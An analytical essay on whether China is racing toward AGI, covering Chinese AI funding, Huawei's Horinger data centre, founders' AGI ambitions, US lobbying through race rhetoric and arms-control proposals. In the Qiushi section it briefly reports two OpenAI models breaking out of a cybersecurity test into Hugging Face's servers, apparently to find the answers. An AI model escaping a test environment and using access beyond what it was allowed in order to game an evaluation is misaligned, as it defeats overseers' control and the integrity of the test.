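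Some of the money that did reach data centres was wasted. Local governments raced to build them to meet official targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them or whether the grid could supply the power. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China reports that China uses about 28 percent of its cloud capacity, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States. Under the new plan, a national network would therefore send work to idle machines, mainly to get more out of scarce chips.

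### What the military buys

Military purchases are the hardest part to observe. According to the defence publisher Janes, the Five-Year Plan prioritises the PLA's shift to "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and unmanned systems. The plan also has a chapter on "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities", the current official phrase for getting civilian and military organisations to work together. Neither shows what the PLA has bought. CSET's study of PLA contracts suggested that China might be spending as much on military AI as the United States, but it covered all kinds of AI.

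The PLA clearly wants drones and faster command systems, but how much it spends on them is much less certain. There is no good public evidence that it is buying or commissioning AGI. Its purchases may understate its access to advanced AI, because the best Chinese companies publish models that anyone, including the armed forces, can download.

### What the companies say they are building

Company founders have been much more direct about AGI than officials. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, has described research on superintelligence and how to control it. In January 2026 Zhipu and Tsinghua University held the AGI-Next summit in Beijing, where Tang and Yang spoke alongside researchers from Alibaba and Tencent,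 according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

Alibaba is the most important case because it has the money to pursue AGI. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in early 2025 that the company's ultimate goal was AGI, which he defined as AI able to perform more than 80 percent of human capabilities. He gave a commercial reason, arguing that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so AGI would create the world's largest industry. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Alibaba among the companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence. Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) on computing over three years, or about $17 billion a year, compared with the $78 billion that Amazon alone spent on capital projects in 2024.

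These statements need some discounting because founders have to attract investors and staff. Qian argues in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* that "AGI" is often just a business buzzword, and describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai where the joke is that it is "all about bubbles". Some executives have been sceptical, including Robin Li of Baidu, who said that the most powerful AI was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there. Still, DeepSeek and Moonshot have built models close to the best in the world, which they would hardly need to do if AGI were only a slogan to them.

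The Chinese government has shown interest in these companies without adopting their goals. Xi and Premier Li Qiang both met Liang in the weeks after R1's release. In ChinaTalk's debate, the Skeptic points out that the best seats at Xi's meeting went to hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD. Liang discussed the government's annual work report with Li Qiang, but the published report promoted applications of large models and did not endorse AGI.

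### Computing power

An AGI project on the American model would need a huge number of chips in one place, so data centres are useful evidence of both ability and intention. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, examines one of China's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia.

Researchers examined satellite photographs of three groups of nearly identical buildings. They excluded one group because it had few cooling towers, and AI servers give off far more heat than ordinary ones. From the size and number of cooling units on four other buildings, they estimated that those buildings could power 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Blurred colours on some of the fans showed that they were turning, and three buildings seemed to be in use. Using estimates of Huawei's chip sales, the researchers concluded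 that the buildings probably held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.

A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of Nvidia's H100, an American chip that analysts use as a yardstick. The Horinger site is therefore equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At the top of the range, it would be about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

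| Computing power | Equivalent in H100 chips |
|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger site, November 2026 | 81,000 |
| Horinger, forecast for early 2028 | 141,000 |
| All Ascend 910C chips sold by March 2026 | 690,000 |
| Foreign cloud services available to China, 2026 | 1 million |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.1 million |
| Foreign cloud services available to China, forecast for the end of 2027 | 2.8 million |

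Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) provides the forecast for Horinger, and the third row is calculated from Cottier and Bye's figure of 907,000 chips sold. Even combined in one place, all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026 would have made a smaller cluster than Colossus 2.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese factories expand. But Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine times over the same period.

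Chinese developers have more computing power than Chinese factories can supply, because they rent it abroad. If the South China Morning Post's figures for foreign cloud services, as reported by the Russian trade site ServerNews (October 2026), are right, the rented capacity is about 12 times Horinger's. It is also vulnerable to US action. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* that in November the US government and American AI companies acted against rented chips, smuggled chips and the use of American models' output to train Chinese ones.

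Legal exports of American chips could increase China's computing power faster than Huawei can. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States sold China three million H200s in 2026, the chips would provide more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. Trump's decision to allow H200 sales may therefore matter more to China's prospects of building AGI than any Chinese subsidy.

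### The gap between models

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than one would expect from their hardware. In September 2026 the Chinese writer Zhou Li argued that the gap was narrowing, citing Moonshot's Kimi K3. On its release in July, Kimi K3 ranked fourth of 189 models on the overall index compiled by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In August, outside experts estimated that China was six months or less behind. By late November, Parekh put the lag at nine months, up from an earlier range of three to six months.

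These estimates shift with every major release, so a change of a few months is weak evidence about the trend. They also compare only released models, so they miss systems like the one OpenAI was testing in July, which was stronger than its flagship.

Efficient training methods, rented chips and learning from American models' output help to explain how Chinese companies kept up. The United States is trying to cut off their access to the rented chips and the model output. Chinese companies are also trying to train models on domestic chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on a domestic cluster of 50,000 chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim, along with leaked remarks by Liang about Huawei's equipment. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese hardware can already support a large training run, though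 not one on the scale of the biggest American sites.

### American programmes in Chinese arguments

Chinese and American writers use the other country's programmes in similar ways. Zhou presents Stargate, a private venture, as part of a US government effort to preserve the American lead and cites its full $500 billion. American commentators had similarly inflated Chinese government spending.

Gao Wen heads the state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI. In February 2025 he wrote in People's Daily that AI was moving from its "weak" to its "strong" stage, and called it a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Like Feigenbaum in 1983, he knew the subject well and ran research that would benefit from more public money.

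American export controls have been the clearest influence on Chinese spending. Triolo finds the new five-year plan more concerned with security and with breaking foreign control of key technologies than the previous one, which China drafted before the 2022 controls. Schaefer attributes the new plan's emphasis on using computers efficiently to the chip shortage. The plan's account of the international situation includes a complaint about "hegemony and power politics" but names no country. China was already subsidizing chips before the controls, but the controls probably increased the subsidies and made them easier to defend.

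The United States restricted chip exports to China because it feared Chinese AI, and the restrictions gave Chinese officials a good reason to fund a chip industry that Washington could not control. This is a familiar kind of security dilemma. There is less evidence that American work on AGI itself has led China to spend more.

### The Qiushi essay on loss of control

On 16 November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan on the problems of governing AI internationally. In one sentence, Qing Yuan warns that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that, during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to "Trump on superintelligence"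 (LessWrong, November 2026). The journal's website republished the passage on 27 November, so it was unlikely to be an editorial slip.

The journal's website had already published a commentary in July by Zhong Yan on an accident at OpenAI. Two of the company's models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, apparently to find the test's answers. Zhong concluded that the risk of losing control was real and blamed the American preference for leaving AI to the market.

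The essay is evidence that at least one senior figure in China takes superintelligence seriously. ChinaTalk's Believer had argued a year and a half earlier that people who worry about AI threatening human survival must think such AI is possible. Qing suggests that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and attacks "individual countries" for splitting the industry with export controls. The essay does not propose slowing down. A government could publish such an essay because it feared AGI, wanted to embarrass the United States, or both.

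### Applications first, or a hidden race?

Most specialists think China's government mainly wants useful applications and independence from foreign suppliers. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) reached much the same conclusion. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The German Marshall Fund's study of the Five-Year Plan, *China's Next Technology Push*, finds that Beijing puts wide use ahead of an exclusive focus on the most advanced research. This view fits the scattered funding, the AI Plus targets and the months Baidu waited in 2023 for permission to release its chatbot.

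The view that China has chosen to focus on applications rather than AGI does not explain its companies very well. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have pursued general capability for years, and the state has neither stopped them nor told them to aim lower. A shortage of chips might also have forced China to concentrate on applications, whatever its leaders preferred. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes Chinese developers' pursuit of other kinds of progress to both the industry's constraints and Beijing's policies. If the constraints matter more, a large supply of American chips could change China's behaviour even if its leaders' goals stayed the same.

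The opposing view is that China is moving towards a race or concealing one. Its supporters can cite the Five-Year Plan's language about competition, its proposal to explore "ultra-large" computing clusters, and the founders' statements. They can also argue that China may not follow the American route to AGI. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* calls general AI a key strategic goal of research in both countries, and recommends that the US government watch Chinese work more closely and fund alternatives to language models. If Chinese scientists found a method that needed fewer chips, Americans who judged China's progress by counting its data centres would underestimate it.

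A hidden race is hard to reconcile with China's limited supply of chips, though. A secret project using domestic chips would have to take much of Huawei's output from companies that already cannot get enough. Rented computers could make up the difference, but a government trying to hide an AGI programme would be unlikely to run it in foreign data centres that the US government could cut off. Chinese officials also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, which would be strange if China were racing to build AGI. Leading Chinese companies also publish their models, so American rivals can study them. A method that needs few chips would avoid the first two objections, but nobody has produced evidence that China has one.

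On present evidence, the first view better describes the government, and the second describes some companies' ambitions. A threat report could fairly warn that China has capable developers who want AGI and a state that could decide to back them, but not that the state has made that decision.

ChinaTalk suggested watching for a change in official tone combined with an effort to concentrate resources. Signs would include scattered chips being moved to a few very large sites and leading companies no longer publishing their models and methods. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge him to build a bomb. But companies also have commercial reasons to keep secrets, so a similar halt in publishing by Chinese laboratories would be weaker evidence than the American one was in 1942.

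## The dispute over calling it an arms race, 2018–2026

In 2018 Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's research chief, wanted the United States to spend more on AI but said of an AI arms race that "we're not yet in it". Two years later Will Roper, who bought weapons for the Air Force, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". In January 2026 Hegseth mentioned "the AI arms race" in passing, in a sentence about replaceable parts. In *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, Singh (2026) objects that Hegseth took the race for granted instead of arguing that it existed.

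The wording matters for budgets because an official who describes an arms race can present AI funding as a necessity, rather than having to explain why AI deserves more money than other important technologies.

### What counts as an arms race

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace strictly defined an arms race as abnormally fast growth in military spending in two or more countries at once, caused by their rivalry and not by domestic politics. The countries must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely connected foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25. Britain and Germany before the First World War and the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War are classic cases. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, but most look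 for an unusually rapid build-up.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre applied this definition to AI. He thought the United States and China arguably met its conditions of comparable capabilities and connected policies, but not its spending condition. Bloomberg Government had counted $5 billion of AI research in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, or about 0.7 percent of the total. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and called the contest an "adoption competition", won by whichever military learns to use the technology better.

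AI's share of the budget is only a rough substitute for Wallace's test, which concerns growth. The Pentagon requested a $1.5 trillion budget for fiscal year 2027, including about 4 percent for AI. The total request was 42 percent larger than the previous year's budget, four times Wallace's threshold. But the defence bills of December 2026 contained $1.141 trillion, which would be only about 8 percent more than the 2026 budget, before inflation. Much of the AI request was also for drones, which the Pentagon had reasons besides China to buy.

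Wallace's definition requires a second country, and the evidence on China is thinner. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* covers a December 2026 estimate by a Washington consultancy that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States. The estimate supports the idea of a serious military rivalry, but it covers all equipment, not AI specifically. Nobody outside China has reliable figures for how fast its military spending on AI is growing.

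The other common objection is that AI is not a weapon. Scharre compares it to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which changed war and nearly everything else. Hatz, citing a 2019 article by Matthijs Maas, finds that most scholars reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole for this reason, but accept that there could be an arms race in its military uses. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many such races among many countries rather than a single one between the United States and China.

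Because AI is a general-purpose technology, it is also hard to tell who is ahead. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* notes that the leading companies compete for revenue and market share. It adds that analysts disagree about which of the many available statistics matter for strategy, so "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants".

"Arms race" is a poor description of AI development in general. It may fit drones and military software, but confirming that would require better figures from China.

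### Dangers without an arms race

Scharre thought "security dilemma" described countries' position better than "arms race," but he still saw danger, especially from speed. Robert Work, the former deputy defense secretary, had asked what the United States would do if a rival handed decisions to machines that were faster than people, even if the decisions were bad. Each side might automate more to keep up, until neither could control the pace of a battle or easily stop it. Automated trading has caused sudden "flash crashes" in financial markets, but war has no regulator who can pause it the way market regulators can pause trading.

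His other worry was that armed forces would skip tests in order to field AI first. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Four crashes during its development killed 30 American service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which then caused the crash that killed 19 of them. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. Because the pressure came from a budget and not from a rival, the Osprey is a better example of careless testing than of racing, but a race would add to this existing problem.

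Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of running one. They worried that either could encourage developers to neglect safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines, adopts the distinction and argues that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and cooperation less likely.

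Distinguishing a real race from a mistaken belief in one is useful because the remedies differ. Better intelligence about China could correct a false belief that it is racing, but would not stop two governments that really were racing. Limits on computing power might slow a real race without correcting a false belief.

### Who spread the story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which he circulated in 2025 and published as a book chapter in 2026. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But in a passage that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, he calls it plausible that the leading country in AI could at some point hold its advantage indefinitely.

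In April 2026 he released "When the chips are down", a paper on technology companies as power brokers, with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Much of the research appears in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article by one of the four. It traces what executives, investors and officials have said about China since 2017 and compares those statements with the policies they wanted, the contracts they won and the jobs they took.

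| Who used the argument | What they said | What they wanted or received |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition and similar products would put American companies behind Chinese ones | Lighter regulation |
| Scale AI | Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States | A $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022 |
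| Palantir | Alex Karp said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would | Contracts worth up to $10 billion |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | A website it funded warned that a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times | Faster data centre construction, government customers and looser copyright rules |

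According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 that a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" was already under way. He said his company could keep up only with billions in government money. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The government did not provide the billions, and OpenAI raised its money from Microsoft and other investors instead.

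People who believed there was a race disagreed about how to win it. Under Biden, officials who thought the first country to reach AGI might dominate the rest tried to keep advanced chips from China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how an early concern about anyone misusing advanced AI had narrowed to a concern about China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported tighter chip controls, as did researchers at institutes funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. Under Trump, the White House adviser David Sacks defined victory as a world running on American technology, which was a reason to sell chips abroad. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

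People therefore cited the same race to justify both withholding chips and exporting them. This suggests that some of them used it to defend policies they already preferred, though people on the same side of a real race also disagree about strategy.

Comparing what advocates said with what they gained shows who had a motive to exaggerate, but not whether talk of China won Palantir and Scale AI their contracts. The Pentagon may simply have wanted what they were selling. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are sincere. It also discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, which it lists among the influences on Biden's policy.

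Rendall and colleagues see an older pattern here, in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in competition exaggerate a foreign threat. The missile executive Thomas Lanphier was a good example in 1958. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* adds that calling AI competition an arms race can win American companies support from other governments as well as their own.

### Race talk as an argument against regulation

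Much of this lobbying was for fewer rules, not for government money. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He sets aside whether "race" is the right word and asks whether the sacrifice would make a country more secure. It would do so only if a lead gained by moving faster lasted, regulation slowed companies significantly, and the extra speed added more security than the rules would have provided.

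Abiri doubts that leads in AI last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. This is good evidence about the recent past but weaker evidence about a future in which AI systems do most AI research, because many advocates of racing expect leads to grow at that point.

His evidence that rules need not slow companies comes largely from environmental law, where a review found generally small effects on competitiveness. He credits emission standards with helping to create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. The comparison with AI is encouraging but inexact, because a delay of a few months matters less to a car maker than to an AI company whose best model may be out of date within a year.

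Abiri's strongest argument is about security. Without safeguards, companies may release systems that help a country's enemies conduct cyberattacks, spread propaganda or eventually make biological weapons. A rule that prevents this protects the country whether or not a rival adopts the same rule. In the longer run, Abiri fears that governments will rush to deploy AGI they cannot control.

American politicians have made the opposite case. According to Lawfare, Vice President JD Vance worried that if Americans paused AI development for safety, they might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it, but Congress did not enact it.

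Speeches and votes cannot show whether talk of a race changed anyone's mind. A survey experiment could test this by giving people the same proposal for spending or regulation and mentioning a Chinese threat only to a randomly chosen group. Such direct evidence is scarce. Abiri cites related work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon, who documented biases that lead people to favour competitive strategies. Their work makes it plausible that race talk persuades people, but it does not show how persuasive such talk is about AI. An experiment on voters would also reveal little about senators, who have lobbyists and classified briefings to consider.

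### The case for taking the race seriously

A warning about an AI arms race can be true even if the person giving it will profit. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin criticises the belief in a decisive race for AGI but accepts that both the competition with China and the risks are real. China's leaders write openly about international competition in technology, its armed forces want AI, and several of its companies say they are trying to build AGI.

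A government that fell behind in AI could lose far more than one that fell behind in a particular weapon. Scharre rejects the phrase "arms race" by comparing AI to electricity, but his figures on industrialisation show how much a general-purpose technology can matter. In 1790 China produced about a third of the world's manufactured goods and India about a quarter. By 1900, after Europe had industrialised, their shares had fallen to 6 percent and less than 2 percent, and European states went on to occupy or control most of the world's land. A rival's civilian progress in AI is also partly military progress, because the same model can help a company write software and an intelligence agency break into a network.

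Supporters of racing need not prove that China has an AGI programme now. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which opposes racing, lists among its supporters' assumptions that another country is racing "or is likely to race in the future". American analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb almost four years later than it came. AI programmes are harder to count than missiles, so a similar error is possible. If AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly, even a small lead might keep growing, and a country that waited for proof might be unable to catch up.

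Suppose that preparing for a race that never comes does 1 unit of harm, and that failing to prepare for a real one does 20. Preparation is then worthwhile if the chance of a real race is above about 5 percent. This is the logic of insurance, and it is hard to fault as long as a false alarm wastes only money. But preparing may itself persuade the rival to race. If that made a false alarm as harmful as failing to prepare for a real race, the chance would have to be above 50 percent. Much of the dispute is about how much harm a false alarm would do.

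The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that the US and Chinese governments are already in a "suicide region", where they know that AGI is dangerous but fear the other side getting it first even more. This would follow if both believed that the winner takes everything, but there is much better evidence that Washington believes this than that Beijing does.

### How a false belief could start a race

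Suppose American officials wrongly conclude that China is racing to AGI. They restrict its access to chips, increase military spending and announce that they intend to win. In response, Chinese officials decide that the United States wants to dominate them, and they fund a programme they would otherwise have left to companies. American officials then cite the programme as proof that they were right.

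Scharre offers an example from the First World War, when German interest in chemical weapons came partly from fear of French work on poison gas. Both sides suffered more, and neither gained much of an advantage. In AI, American export controls have already strengthened the case for Chinese chip subsidies. American talk of a race may also have weakened the case for safety rules in China, though the evidence here is one person's remark. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line about a race made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

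Suspicion can cut off the contacts that might correct a mistake. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from the Bennett School at Cambridge, includes contributions from the strategist Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Taro Kono. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the anthology argues that the arms-race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling.

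Once a government has reacted to a warning, a rival's build-up no longer shows whether the warning was true, since the reaction might have caused it. Other evidence is more informative:

| Question | If the warning was true | If the reaction created the race | China so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the build-up start? | Before the other country's threats or restrictions | Soon after them | Chip subsidies predate the 2022 controls but probably grew because of them |
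| Where is the computing power going? | To a few large sites under state direction, from the start | To such sites only after the restrictions | No concerted state effort to concentrate it |
| What happens when the other country holds back? | The build-up continues | The build-up slows | Nobody has really tried |
| Who believes the warning? | People with nothing to gain from it, too | Mainly people who want money or fewer rules | Most specialists doubt that the state is racing to AGI |

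The third question would be the most revealing, but a government that tries to answer it by holding back takes a risk if the warning was true. It could reduce the risk by starting with something small and reversible. Even then, a rival might slow down for its own reasons, or only appear to slow down.

### Proposals to break the cycle

The least expensive remedy would be an independent review of claims about a rival before officials use them to request funding. Kennedy's panel on Soviet cybernetics did something similar in 1963. Reviewers would need access to secret intelligence, enough technical knowledge to judge it, and no stake in the budget. They could also choose their measures in advance to make it harder for anyone to pick statistics that suit them. Singh argues that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is winning, so the figures come from people who profit from them.

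That is also the main objection, because many of the people best able to judge advanced AI work for those companies or hope to. An independent panel could underestimate a rival as badly as the intelligence agencies did in 1949. Officials can also ignore a sceptical finding, as Kahn and Cooper ignored their own doubts about Japan.

Verified limits would deal with the race whether it is real or imagined. Rendall and colleagues review proposals for a moratorium on the most advanced AI, an international agency to regulate superintelligence, and an international monopoly on advanced research, modelled on the plans for atomic energy in 1946. Governments might not accept the inspections that such agreements require. In the long run, better algorithms could let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and inspectors who counted chips would miss it.

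RAND's collection of papers on an AGI race concludes that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. It suggests new arrangements, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Hatz describes a related proposal called "Chips for Peace", whose members would regulate their own advanced AI, share the benefits widely, and jointly withhold essential inputs from countries that refused to join. Outsiders could reasonably see any such club as a way for the leading countries to stay ahead, as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

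Sharing safety research requires less from governments. Rendall and colleagues argue that no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to publish whatever makes AI safer. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. But rivals are least likely to trust each other when they most need to, and a later study by Jeffrey Ding, which Hatz summarises, found that sharing more complex safety technology requires close cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side may have to reveal sensitive information.

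Scharre told Rodriguez that a complete ban on autonomous weapons was unrealistic but that "circuit breakers", like those that halt trading in a financial crash, were vital. Armed forces would have to agree on them, or at least install their own, but a commander might hesitate to stop his machines if the enemy's were still running.

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments considered opening official talks on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Transformer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading the American effort. He had written that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", a position that leaves China little to negotiate.
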